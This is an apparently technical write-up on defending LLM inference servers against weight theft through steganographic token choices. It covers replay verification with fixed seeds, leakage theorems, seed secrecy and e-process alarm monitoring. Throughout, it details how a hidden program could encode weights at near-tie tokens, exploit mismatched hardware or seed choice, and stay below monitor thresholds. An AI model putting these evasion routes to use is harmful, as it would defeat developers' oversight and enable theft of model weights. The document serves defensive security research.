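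The 0.5% also leaves out the information carried by the positions of suspicious tokens. If a developer tolerates these tokens at 0.5% of positions, a thief can encode up to another 0.045 bits per token by choosing where they appear. This would raise the total to about 0.13 bits per token and shorten the theft from 370 days to about 240. Compressing the weights fourteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would cut these times to 27 and 17 days.

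Rinberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the admissible sets by having the inference server choose among high-likelihood tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The verifier would apply the same rule and accept only one of them. Rounding could still give the two machines different sets of qualifying tokens, so some positions would remain ambiguous. The rule would also add a little work for the inference server, and the researchers have not tested it.

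### Longer prompts

The main experiment used ordinary chat prompts, but many customers send long documents. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with prompts of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-document tasks. Each model answered 100 prompts of each length, again with up to 500 tokens per answer.

The trade-off between false positives and leakage worsened slightly as the prompts grew, an effect the researchers describe as relatively minor. That is reassuring for documents of a few dozen pages. The test doesn't cover prompts of 100,000 tokens or more, or answers of many thousands of tokens.

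### Matched and mismatched hardware

Rinberg and colleagues varied the models, thresholds and noise widths, but don't report varying the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues varied the hardware when they tested the gap score, and found that its effect depends strongly on the model. The table shows the gap a verifier would have to accept to pass 99% or 99.9% of tokens from each server, excluding tokens that its filters had dropped. The verifier was again a single H200 running vLLM.

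| Server | Llama 3.1 8B, 99% | Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99% | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Four H200s | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| One A100 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Four A100s | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 0.00 | 0.12 | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Faulty: weights quantized to 4 bits | 1.04 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 3.07 |
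| Faulty: wrong seed | 5.58 | 8.02 | 4.27 | 6.70 |

For Llama, changing the hardware or software made almost no difference, and every honest server was easy to distinguish from the faulty ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest gaps from a single honest A100 exceeded those from a model quantized to 4 bits. The researchers couldn't tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the software that runs it caused this.

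They then tested how well the average gap over a batch of tokens separated honest servers from faulty ones, allowing false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. When the server matched the verifier, they reliably detected every fault on all three models within a few thousand tokens, including small faults such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

A developer with mixed hardware might instead pool honest answers from all its vLLM set-ups and treat the whole range as normal. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the pooled detector still caught 4-bit weights within about 1,000 tokens. It needed up to 10,000 tokens to catch a smaller fault, in which the key-value cache (the server's record of the earlier text) was stored with only 8 bits per number. Even with 10,000 tokens, it did no better than guessing on the temperature change.

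The pooled detector also missed a subtler version of the earlier sampling bug. This version picked between only the two most likely tokens at 1% of positions, so it resembles a leak of 0.01 bits per token. The researchers detected it with 10,000 tokens when they looked only at the largest 0.01% of gaps. A thief who used only near-ties would not produce such large gaps.

For practical use, the team suggests a simpler way to set the tolerance. The developer makes a small deliberate change to one reference set-up, such as switching to an 8-bit cache, and accepts any server whose outputs differ by no more than that change produces. This works for quality control, where the developer may not care about small differences. It could weaken protection against theft, because an attacker could use all of the tolerance, and the 8-bit cache produced gaps of up to 1.80 at the 99.9% level on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

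Mismatched hardware therefore weakens the leakage bound even where the developer can still detect large faults. If the verifier judged tokens by the gap alone, then to pass 99.9% of the honest tokens in the table it would have to accept gaps of up to 4.02 from a single A100, compared with 0.01 from a matching H200. On the related Qwen3-32B, a tolerance of only 0.46 admitted a second token at a fifth of positions. A developer serving a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B would need a verifier that matches each type of server. Otherwise, it would face either many more false positives or a much faster leak.

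## What has been proved, and what it assumes about the seed

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on how much an attacker can send past a verifier, and the leakage bound in the previous section is a practical version of the first. All three assume that the malicious program on the server cannot choose the seed. The second and third also assume that the accomplice outside never learns it. This extra assumption is meant to give lower limits, but the formula printed for one of the two is wrong.

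### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game between attackers and a referee. Here the attackers are the malicious program and its accomplice, and their opponent is a warden, which consists of the verifier and its rule for flagging answers.

1. The program and the accomplice agree on a plan. They may share a secret key of any length.
2. The referee draws a random secret of n bits and a random seed.
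3. The program receives both and writes an answer.
4. The warden checks the answer against the seed. If it flags the answer, the attackers lose.
5. The accomplice reads the answer and states the secret. The attackers win only if every bit is right.

In the full game the accomplice also receives the seed. In a restricted version they see only the answer.

The random secret stands for the weights, which the researchers treat as incompressible. Since a thief can compress weights, n should be their size after compression. The game leaves out the prompt because a real attacker would have picked a favourable one beforehand. An accomplice who gets 99% of the bits right loses the game, though a thief could probably repair a slightly damaged model with further training.

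A warden is "(α, ε)-exfiltration secure" if it meets two conditions:

- Whatever the seed, it flags an honest answer with a probability of at most α. This is an answer false-positive rate.
- No attackers recover the secret with a probability more than ε above that of a blind guess, which succeeds once in 2ⁿ tries.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a warden could flag everything or nothing.

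Suppose the secret is 8 bits long, with 256 possible values, and the warden would accept only four different answers. The accomplice can link each answer to at most one value, so the attackers win at most 4 times in 256, or 1.6% of the time. A blind guess wins 0.4% of the time, so ε is about 1.2%.

The second condition means little for a single answer and a terabyte of weights, because even a free choice from Qwen3's whole vocabulary carries only about 8,600 bits in 500 tokens. The useful measure is the number of secret bits an answer can carry before the attackers start to fail, which gives a leak rate.

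### When the accomplice knows the seed

Theorem 5.1 covers the full game, so it does not assume the seed is secret. The warden calculates the probability that an honest server with that seed would produce the whole answer, where only rounding noise can change the outcome. It converts this probability into an average surprise per token, as a perplexity filter does, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold of r bits.

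At most 2^(ℓr) answers of ℓ tokens can pass, by the same counting argument as for a perplexity filter, so choosing among them conveys at most ℓr bits. With r at 0.1, a 500-token answer can carry 50 bits. Stealing the weights in the reference deployment would then take 320 days, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit into six answers.

Rinberg and colleagues think a skilled attacker could come close to this limit. They also point out that many prompts and seeds have far fewer than 2^(ℓr) acceptable answers, and in those cases the attacker can send much less.

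The theorem's limit on false alarms is much weaker. Every flagged answer has an honest probability below 2^(−ℓr). With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^ℓ possible answers of that length, so the chance that an honest server produces a flagged one is at most

α = V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓr) = 2^(ℓ × (log₂V − r)).

No probability exceeds 1, so the formula constrains the false-positive rate only if r is larger than log₂V, which is about 17.2 bits for Qwen3. By our calculation, guaranteeing an answer false-positive rate of 1% on 500-token answers requires a threshold of about 17.23 bits per token. At that threshold, the leakage limit is higher than the capacity of the whole vocabulary. At the more useful threshold of 0.1 bits per token, the formula guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 2^8,550.

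No threshold makes both halves of the theorem informative at once. The true false-positive rate can be far lower than the formula's bound, because an honest server with a fixed seed usually produces one of a few very likely answers. But the developer has to measure that rate on honest traffic, which gives an average over seeds and prompts, and under the definition the rate must hold for every seed.

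The leakage half has a smaller gap between theory and practice. It assumes the probabilities add up to no more than 1, but a real verifier has only estimates of them. The short Gumbel-Max formula in the previous section gives the prescribed token 50% and can give dozens of others a few percent each, so the total can exceed 1. Counting the admissible tokens at each position avoids this problem.

### When the accomplice sees only the text

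Without the seed, the accomplice cannot tell the few tokens the program chose from the many the seed forced, so the forced tokens act as noise that obscures the message.

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 rest on a simplified model of this situation, in which each position allows q tokens with probability p and otherwise allows only the prescribed one. Rinberg and colleagues use p = 2% and q = 2 as working values.

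Theorem 5.2 puts the tightest restrictions on the program. A trusted machine releases the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the one before. Each draw depends on the text so far, through a cryptographic hash function, so the program cannot look ahead. The seed must also be longer than the answer. Otherwise the program could send the accomplice the seed itself. The limit printed in the paper is

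log₂q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log₂(q − 1) bits per token,

where h(x) = −x log₂x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of an event with probability x.

With the paper's values, this comes to 1 − h(0.98), which we calculate as about 0.86 bits per token. That is far too high, since a choice between two tokens at 2% of positions carries about 0.02 bits per token even if the accomplice knows where the choices are. Two extreme cases show that the formula is wrong and not just cautious. If p is 0, the program never has a choice, yet the formula gives 1 bit per token. If p is 50%, the formula gives 0 bits, although the program has a choice at half the positions.

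The formula is mistaken because it counts every forced token as wrong. In the proof, a forced token is random, so with two tokens to choose from it matches the intended one half the time. When 98% of tokens are forced, the formula treats 98% of the bits as wrong, and the accomplice could flip them all and read almost the whole message. In the proof's channel, 49% of the bits are wrong, and flipping them doesn't help. That channel carries 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token.

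This figure is our correction and does not appear in the paper's latest version. It is only a rough guide, because forced tokens in real text are not random choices between two equally likely words.

Theorem 5.3 does not assume the token-by-token release. It assumes instead that the hash function uses a secret key and that the program may evaluate it only a limited number of times, in proportion to the answer's length. The program can therefore look ahead a little for a continuation with many free choices. The limit on leakage is p × log₂q bits per token plus a small margin for luck, which gives about 0.02 bits per token.

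The last three rows of the table use the paper's values of 2% and two tokens. All the figures are our calculations.

| Theorem | Does the accomplice know the seed? | Draws the program can see | Limit, bits per token | Days to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, with a threshold of 0.1 | Yes | All | 0.1 | 320 |
| 5.2, as printed | No | Only up to the current token | 0.86 | 37 |
| 5.2, from the channel in its proof | No | Only up to the current token | 0.0003 | about 110,000 |
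| 5.3 | No | A limited number ahead | 0.02 | 1,600 |

The researchers suggest enforcing the limit in Theorem 5.3 by requiring the server to send tokens at a minimum speed, which leaves little time for a search. Hashing is fast, so a program that only had to hash could still do many evaluations in that time. But the program also has to run the model on a continuation to learn whether it contains near-ties, which is much slower.

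The margin for luck matters in short answers. With p at 2%, a 500-token answer has ten free positions on average, but about one answer in 300 has at least twenty. An attacker who could discard the answers with few free positions would exceed the limit.

### How realistic the 2% is

Based on the available measurements, 2% is plausible for ordinary chat. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated a seed-aware attacker on four models, between 0.7% and 4.7% of positions had a second token the attacker could use. The share depended on the model and on how wide a gap the attacker was willing to exploit.

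A developer who wants few false alarms may have to allow more than 2%. Honest servers usually send the prescribed token even at the closest near-ties, so a verifier that accepts nearly all honest tokens must accept a second token at many positions where no honest server needed it.

All these figures come from ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues say it is still unknown how often adversarial prompts would leave more than one token acceptable.

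For Gumbel-Max sampling, it's possible to calculate how bad this could get. Suppose the verifier accepts the runner-up whenever its total is within δ of the winner's. At temperature T, and averaged over random seeds, the share of positions with such a near-tie cannot exceed

1 − e^(−δ/T),

whatever the prompt. The share approaches this ceiling when a great many tokens are equally likely. For a δ of 0.05 and a temperature of 1, the ceiling is 4.9%, so a hostile prompt could raise the leak from 0.02 to about 0.05 bits per token and cut the theft from 1,600 days to about 650.

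A temperature of 0.25 raises the ceiling to 18%, which is a reason not to let the attacker set the temperature. A wide tolerance raises it further, to 98% at the gap of 4.02 that Qwen3-30B-A3B required on a mismatched A100. The 2% model therefore holds against hostile prompts only if the verifier's hardware closely matches the server's.

### Keeping the seed secret

The verifier has to know the seed in any design. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues call this "pretty doable in practice" in the discussion of an online summary of their work. Hiding the seed from attackers is harder, and how much harder depends on the attacker.

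The seed is easier to hide from the accomplice. Rinberg and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, making the seed too long to find by trying every possibility and hashing it together with a secret key. Someone who knows or guesses the seed still can't compute the draws without the key.

A stronger version also feeds the text so far into the hash, as both Theorem 5.2 and Theorem 5.3 require. Replay still works in a single pass, because the verifier already has the whole served text. Speculative decoding becomes harder, because the server checks several proposed tokens at once, before it has accepted any of them.

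The key must stay off the inference server because it is so short that even a slow leak could send it out almost at once. If the seeds were predictable, the accomplice could then compute every later draw. The paper isn't entirely clear on this point. One of its designs appears to have the inference server continue the keyed expansion itself, while Theorem 5.3 requires that the attacker not know the key. When the server is fully compromised, both can hold only if a separate trusted machine evaluates the hash.

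Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention two ways to hide the draws from the malicious program by taking the random choice away from the inference server. One is an isolated sampler, a separate machine that receives the model's scores and draws the token. The other is a commit-then-reveal protocol, in which the server makes a choice it can't change later and only then learns the draw. Either way, the attacker becomes seed-blind and can no longer confine its changes to near-ties.

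This is more secrecy than Theorem 5.2 requires. In that theorem, the program has the current draw before it sends the token, so it can still detect a near-tie when it reaches one.

Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these measures need careful engineering, but say the cryptography and extra communication take little time compared with running the model. They don't report measurements. The reference deployment sends about 2.9 million tokens per second, and the traffic inside the data centre depends heavily on what the machines exchange for each token. The figures below are our own estimates.

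| What the machines exchange for each token | Size per token | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-byte hash value, which the server expands itself | 32 bytes | 93 MB per second |
| Scores of the 50 leading tokens, sent to an isolated sampler | about 300 bytes | about 0.9 GB per second |
| Scores of the whole vocabulary, at 2 bytes each | 300 KB | about 870 GB per second |

The first two are modest for a large data centre. Waiting for a reply at every token also adds delay. If each exchange took a tenth of a millisecond, a 500-token answer would arrive 0.05 seconds later. The greater drawback is probably the dependence on another machine, because the developer has to secure it and the service stops if it fails.

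Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if the server were fully compromised, and they also test their detector against an attacker who knows the seed. A developer planning for the worst should do the same, relying on the limit in Theorem 5.1 and treating secrecy as extra protection.

### Why the attacker must not choose the seed

Theorem 5.1 doesn't require the seed to be secret, but it does require that the program not choose it. In the game, the referee draws the seed at random and the program must use it. Each seed has its own set of acceptable answers, so a program that could choose among N seeds after reading the secret could pick an answer from any of those sets and convey up to log₂N additional bits per answer.

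Replay wouldn't detect this, because every token would match the recorded seed. A choice among 1,024 seeds adds at most 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token in a 500-token answer and 0.2 in a 50-token answer. At the 0.39 bits per token estimated earlier for Qwen3-30B-A3B's chat answers, a 50-token answer has about 20 bits of entropy. With a free choice among roughly a million seeds, the attacker could use all of it and leak as much as they could without replay. The developer can't rely on the computation needed to try so many seeds to prevent this, because an attacker can reject most of them without generating a full answer.

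A program that can discard an answer and ask for a new seed until it gets a suitable result is indirectly choosing the seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted random number generator that ties each seed to one request, and a limit on retries that an auditor can check.

Ordinary features of a service can break this rule by accident. A request that times out may run again with a new seed. The researchers suggest that a developer could hold back an answer that fails the check and regenerate it, which gives the program another attempt. Greenblatt proposed sending out only the best of several answers to reduce uploads, but the attacker could choose which answer to send. Choosing among eight candidates conveys 3 bits per answer, unless the verifier replays all eight and the selection too.

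The paper is inconsistent about seeds that customers set. Its threat model lets the outside accomplice control random seeds and settings such as the temperature, but its trust assumptions rule out any influence over the seed and require a fixed configuration for each session. Letting the accomplice choose the seed is less serious than letting the program choose it, because an accomplice who doesn't yet know the secret cannot encode it in the seed. The worst-case limit of Theorem 5.1 therefore still holds. But the accomplice could look for combinations of prompt and seed with unusually many near-ties, and an average measured on random seeds would then understate the leak.

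Letting customers set the seed also gives the accomplice knowledge that Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 assume they lack. The researchers' test of GPT-4o mini relied on such a setting, and they advise developers not to offer it. A service whose customers need repeatable answers could combine the customer's seed with a secret key, so that the same request still gives the same draws but nobody outside the service can predict them.

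### What the accomplice needs in order to decode

To read the hidden message, the accomplice needs the answer and an agreed convention. They also need to know which tokens the program was choosing among, and usually how probable each one was.

In the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated, the accomplice gets this information from the API's log-probabilities, which are token scores that several recent APIs no longer offer. The seed-blind attacker uses up to 16 candidates per position, and if the API returns fewer scores than that, the accomplice cannot recover the message. The reported leak rates for this attacker, 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, are estimates of what the channel could carry under ideal conditions, not measurements from a decoded message.

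Rinberg and colleagues also advise against exposing log-probabilities. Withholding them has little downside for the developer, except that some customers use them.

An accomplice with a stolen small model or a distilled copy can still compute the scores on their own hardware. A copy that differs slightly from the original will cause decoding errors, though, and correcting them uses up some of the capacity.

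## Combining evidence over many answers

Replay gives the developer a score for every token it checks, but not a rule for when to raise an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left that rule to each company's security team. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed one that adds up evidence answer by answer and limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how long the monitoring runs.

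### Why single-token alarms fail

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a customer receives a token that an honest server would almost never send. A patient attacker can evade this rule by sending the runner-up token only at near-ties. A single runner-up proves nothing there, so the only evidence is an unusual number of runners-up over many answers.

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a test has an answer false-positive rate of 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 honest answers is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. A stricter test only delays the first false alarm. At 500 tokens per answer, the reference deployment sends 500 million answers a day, so even a rate of one in a million would produce 500 false alarms a day if the developer checked every answer.

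Karvonen and colleagues average scores over a batch of tokens, which eases the first problem but not the second. They limit false alarms to 1% of honest batches, so a developer who tested one batch after another would still get a false alarm about once every hundred honest batches.

### Which answers to pool

Rinberg and colleagues describe detection in three steps, taken from research on messages hidden across many files. The developer scores each token, pools the scores for an answer, a customer or a machine, and flags any pool whose total exceeds a threshold.

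Pooling the evidence is the hardest step because the developer doesn't know how the thief has spread the message. It could be in all the answers to one customer, in the first token of many customers' answers, or in everything that one GPU produces. An average works well when the message is spread evenly, while a high percentile is better at detecting a concentrated one.

Pooling too widely can hide a leak. Suppose 3% of honest answers show some warning sign, and the developer tolerates up to 5%. One compromised server among 100 shows the sign in 90% of its answers. If the developer pools all 100 servers equally, the overall share rises only to 3.9%, which is too low to raise an alarm. A separate monitor on that server would detect the problem within a few answers. However, pooling too narrowly fails against a thief who leaks a little from each of many servers. A developer can run monitors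 at several levels at once, but each extra monitor can also raise false alarms.

### Seven events per answer

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat each complete answer as one observation. At every mismatch, the verifier measures the gap between the two highest Gumbel-Max totals, because rounding rarely explains a mismatch when the gap is wide.

The monitor then tests the answer against seven thresholds, b₀ to b₆. Event m occurs if the answer contains at least one mismatch at a position where the gap is at least b_m.

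The lowest threshold is zero, so any mismatch triggers that event. The researchers set the other six at the 2nd, 5th, 10th, 20th, 40th and 70th percentiles of the gaps in honest answers. For Qwen3-32B, these thresholds are about 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.46, 1.02 and 2.21. In the earlier Gumbel-Max example the gap was 1.05, so a wrong token would trigger six of the seven events. A wrong token with a gap of 0.03 would trigger only the event with the zero threshold.

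The lowest event is almost useless by itself, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers trigger it, depending on the model. The highest events are rarer in honest traffic, but a careful thief can avoid them. The developer watches all seven so that it doesn't have to guess in advance which events will provide the evidence. The method works even though honest mismatches cluster within answers, because each answer counts only once per event.

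### Calibrating on trusted traffic

For each model, the researchers used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure how often each event occurs. The share in such a small sample could be too low by luck. They therefore use an upper limit on the true rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n honest answers triggered an event, the bound is the rate q at which the chance of seeing k or fewer would be only η:

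Pr(at most k events in n answers, if the true rate is q) = η.

They set η to 0.5% ÷ 7, or about 0.07%, so the chance that any of the seven bounds is too low is at most 0.5%.

These bounds are loose with a sample of only 125 answers. If no answer triggered an event, then (1 − q)¹²⁵ = 0.0007, so the bound q is about 5.6%, and the monitor would have to allow for the event in one of every 18 honest answers. If 50 of the 125 answers (40%) triggered an event, the bound would be about 55%. With 10,000 answers and the same observed shares, the two bounds would be about 0.07% and 42%. A company that sends out hundreds of millions of answers a day could easily collect 10,000, which would make its monitor much more sensitive.

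### Multiplying the evidence

The monitor keeps a number called the evidence for each event, starting at 1. After every answer, it multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (A − q),

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, q is the calibrated bound, and λ is the size of a bet that the event will occur. The monitor must fix λ before it sees the answer.

It chooses λ by estimating the current event rate from the earlier answers. Before answer number j, the estimate is

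r = (number of earlier answers with the event + ½) ÷ j.

The extra half keeps the first few estimates from being exactly 0 or 1. The bet is then

λ = (r − q) ÷ (q × (1 − q)),

but never less than zero or more than 0.5 ÷ q. If the estimated rate isn't above the calibrated bound, the monitor bets nothing and the evidence stays where it is.

When q is 5%, the largest possible λ is 10. An event then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5, and an answer without the event multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The table shows one event on a server that leaks from the start.

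| Answer | Estimated rate beforehand | Bet λ | Did the event occur? | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.5 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 75% | 10 | No | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 9.5 | Yes | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 10 | Yes | 10.5 | 525 |
| 5 | 70% | 10 | Yes | 10.5 | about 5,500 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the average evidence across the seven events reaches 200. If the other six contributed nothing, this event would need evidence of 1,400, which it passes at the fifth answer.

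If the event never occurs, the evidence falls to about 0.29 over the first nine answers. At the tenth, the estimated rate has dropped to 5%, so the monitor stops betting and the evidence stays at that level.

### Why false alarms stay under 1%

Suppose honest answers trigger the event exactly 5% of the time. With the largest bet, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.

If the true rate on honest traffic is below 5%, the average multiplier is below 1. The same holds for smaller bets, because the monitor fixes each one before seeing the result. The expected evidence on honest traffic therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, and neither does the expected average over the seven events.

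Suppose the monitor checks a very large number of honest streams and stops each one when its evidence reaches 200. If more than one stream in 200 reached 200, those streams alone would push the average above 1, because evidence is never negative. So at most 0.5% of honest streams can ever raise an alarm. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general form of this result in 1939, and statisticians now call evidence that behaves this way an e-process.

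Adding the 0.5% chance that a calibrated bound was too low gives a false-positive rate of at most 1% for the whole stream. This limit holds for a stream of any length, so the developer can check the evidence after every answer for years.

The limit applies to one monitor. With a separate monitor on each of 10,000 servers, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each would allow about 50 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all the servers at 0.5%, the developer would have to raise the alarm threshold from 200 to 2 million. The added delay in detection can be small, because at a multiplier of 10.5, four more events in a row are enough to make up for the higher threshold.

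### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 250 chat prompts per model that they had not used for calibration. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed.

Many of the seed-blind attacker's mismatches occur at wide gaps. The monitor raised an alarm on every attack stream and on no honest stream.

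| Model | Estimated leak, bits per token | Days to move 1 TB | Median answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 306 | 6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 202 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 175 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 266 | 14 |

The seed-aware attacker deviates only at near-ties. The researchers tried three settings for how wide a gap the attacker will exploit. Exploiting wider gaps leaks more but increases the risk of detection. The next table shows the share of attack streams that raised an alarm within 250 answers, along with the leak rate in bits per token.

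| Model | Cautious | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B after a median of 85 answers, but missed a faster leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the weights in the reference deployment would take about 1,050 days, or about 75 days if the thief could compress them fourteenfold. On OLMoE, the monitor almost always missed a leak of 0.046 bits per token, a rate at which stealing the full terabyte would take 690 days.

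The seven thresholds help explain the pattern. Under the paper's scoring formula, the bold attacker uses only gaps of up to about 0.17, so its mismatches can trigger only the three lowest events. The cautious attacker stays below about 0.04 and triggers only the lowest event, which most honest answers also trigger on three of the four models. The two mixture-of-experts models also produce more honest mismatches at wider gaps, which raises their calibrated bounds and gives the attacker more room to go undetected. As with the mismatch rates, the researchers don't claim that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

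A longer test might have caught some of the missed leaks, since the reference deployment sends 250 answers in a small fraction of a second. The evidence will eventually grow if an attack keeps any event above its calibrated bound, but the monitor will never catch an attack that stays below every bound. More calibration answers would lower the bounds and leave less room for such an attack, but the researchers didn't test this. They plan instead to bet on the fixed-seed likelihood, which contains more information than seven yes-or-no events.

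Even a successful alarm may come too late to protect a small secret. In the moderate attack on Qwen3-32B, 85 answers of about 450 tokens each would leak roughly 980 bits before the alarm, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

All the attacks began with the first answer, which makes them easier for the monitor to detect. Its bets depend on the average event rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to an attack that follows a long run of honest answers. Suppose an event with a bound of 5% occurs in 2% of the first 10,000 answers, and then an attack raises its rate to 50%. The monitor would not start betting on that event until about 670 answers into the attack. After 10 million honest answers, the delay would be about 670,000 answers. A developer could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues cite work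 by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2024) that uses restarted e-processes to detect changes, but their own monitor doesn't restart.

### The three-class rule as an alarm

For comparison, the researchers turned Rinberg and colleagues' three-class rule into an alarm that goes off at the first answer containing a dangerous token. On the seed-blind attack, it went off on all of the honest streams and none of the attack streams.

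Both failures result from the rule's use of logit rank. The rule classes a token as dangerous only if it ranks below the cutoff, which was 8 in this test. The seed-blind attacker sends only high-ranking tokens, so the rule classes its unlikely ones as suspicious at worst. An honest server occasionally draws a low-ranking token because of the random noise, and if the verifier's replay then differs by enough, the rule classes that token as dangerous.

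For the seed-aware attacks, the hard alarm went off in 63% to 100% of attack streams, but also in at least 98% of honest ones, so the developer could not tell from an alarm whether there was a thief.

These results are stronger evidence against the hard alarm than against the three classes. Rinberg and colleagues suggested logging suspicious tokens and looking for patterns across many of them, and never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Their leakage bound doesn't depend on the hard alarm either. The seed-blind attack produced many suspicious tokens, so a rule that counted them might have caught it, but the comparison didn't include such a rule.

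### A small test pool

The 1,000 streams for each setting all reuse the same 250 answers, so they contain much less information than 1,000 separate trials. A single answer can change the results substantially. On Llama, the hard alarm went off in 63% of streams under the cautious seed-aware attack and in 95.5% under the moderate one. Drawing 250 answers with replacement from a pool of 250 gives a 63% chance of including one particular answer and a 95% chance of including at least one of three. The pool therefore probably contained one answer with a dangerous token under the cautious attack and three under the moderate one.

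The new monitor raised no false alarms on honest streams from any model, but a pool of 250 honest answers is again too small to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1%. The evidence level is more reassuring, because with the answers in their original order it never rose above about 1.2 on any model, far below the threshold of 200. The 1% limit still depends on the proof and its assumptions.

### When the traffic changes

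The proof assumes that future honest answers will trigger each event no more often than its calibrated bound. This requires the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts as during calibration. The bound is an average over prompts, so it may not hold for a particular kind of request.

Longer answers, for example, could cause a false alarm. Suppose each token has a 0.01% chance of triggering an event, independently of the others. About 2% of 200-token answers would trigger it, but 18% of 2,000-token answers would. If customers began asking for longer documents, the share of answers that trigger it could exceed a bound of 5% and set off the alarm.

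An accomplice could exploit the same effect in reverse by asking for short answers. These rarely contain honest mismatches, so the malicious program could add more of its own before the event rate passed the bound. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for different groups of prompts, or recalibrating when the traffic changes.

Calibration also needs a period when the developer knows the server is honest. If the malicious program is already leaking during calibration, its mismatches raise the bounds and the monitor treats them as normal. Karvonen and colleagues assume that calibration answers come from trusted hardware, which would avoid relying on the suspect server. But the trusted hardware would have to produce the same rounding noise as the server.

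Every change of hardware or software may require another trusted period. Each time the developer recalibrates and restarts, that also adds another 1% risk of a false alarm. If this happened every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 52%.

### Conformal calibration

A companion paper by the same three researchers, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, covers how to set the limits for single tokens and single answers. It is due to appear at an IEEE workshop on information forensics and security in Sendai, Japan, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

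Conformal calibration sets a cutoff by ranking the scores of honest tokens. Suppose the developer has 999 such scores, where a higher score means a more suspicious token, and wants a token false-positive rate of 1%. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 990th as the cutoff. If the next honest token is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, its score exceeds the cutoff at most 1% of the time. Unlike the fixed-seed likelihood, this method doesn't require the rounding noise to follow a bell curve.

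A single cutoff gives a 1% token false-positive rate only on average. It might flag almost no honest tokens where the model is nearly certain of the next word, and 3% of them where many words are plausible. The companion paper groups tokens by entropy so that the false-positive rate is about the same in each group.

The paper also includes a test for a whole answer. This test controls the false-alarm rate only for a single check of a fixed amount of text, so if a developer repeated it on many answers, false alarms would again accumulate. A developer could use this test to examine one suspect answer and use the e-process for continuous monitoring.

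### Responding to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, since a software bug or an unusual but legitimate use can also cause one. They suggest starting with a temporary limit on how much text the flagged customers or machines can send. The developer should also verify customers' identities, or a thief could avoid the limit by opening more accounts.

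If the same machines keep producing suspicious output, the developer can isolate them and examine their code changes and access logs. Staff can also ask the customers concerned whether they had an ordinary reason for their requests. Several related alarms on different systems would justify a full incident response.

Investigating customers' answers can invade their privacy. To limit this, Rinberg and colleagues propose counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms, which the developer computes from account names with a secret key and changes after each short period. Staff would then prioritise only accounts whose count passes a set limit. Changing pseudonyms often makes it harder to follow one account over time, so a thief who leaks slowly through a single account could stay below the limit in every period.

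## How many answers to check, and what checking costs

The verifier can base an alarm only on answers it has replayed. Replaying every answer takes a lot of computing, so a developer can check a random sample instead. A small sample can be enough to include a tampered answer, but recognising a careful theft takes many more checks.

### How many checks

Suppose a share p of answers carries hidden data and the verifier picks n answers at random. Each pick misses the tampered answers with probability 1 − p, so the chance of including at least one is

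1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 1%, 459 checks raise this chance to 99%, though Rinberg and colleagues give 460. For a developer who needs more evidence, they calculate that 12,460 checks give a 99% chance of including at least 100 tampered answers. We calculated the other rows of the table ourselves.

| Share of answers tampered with | Checks to include one | Checks to include 100 |
|---|---|---|
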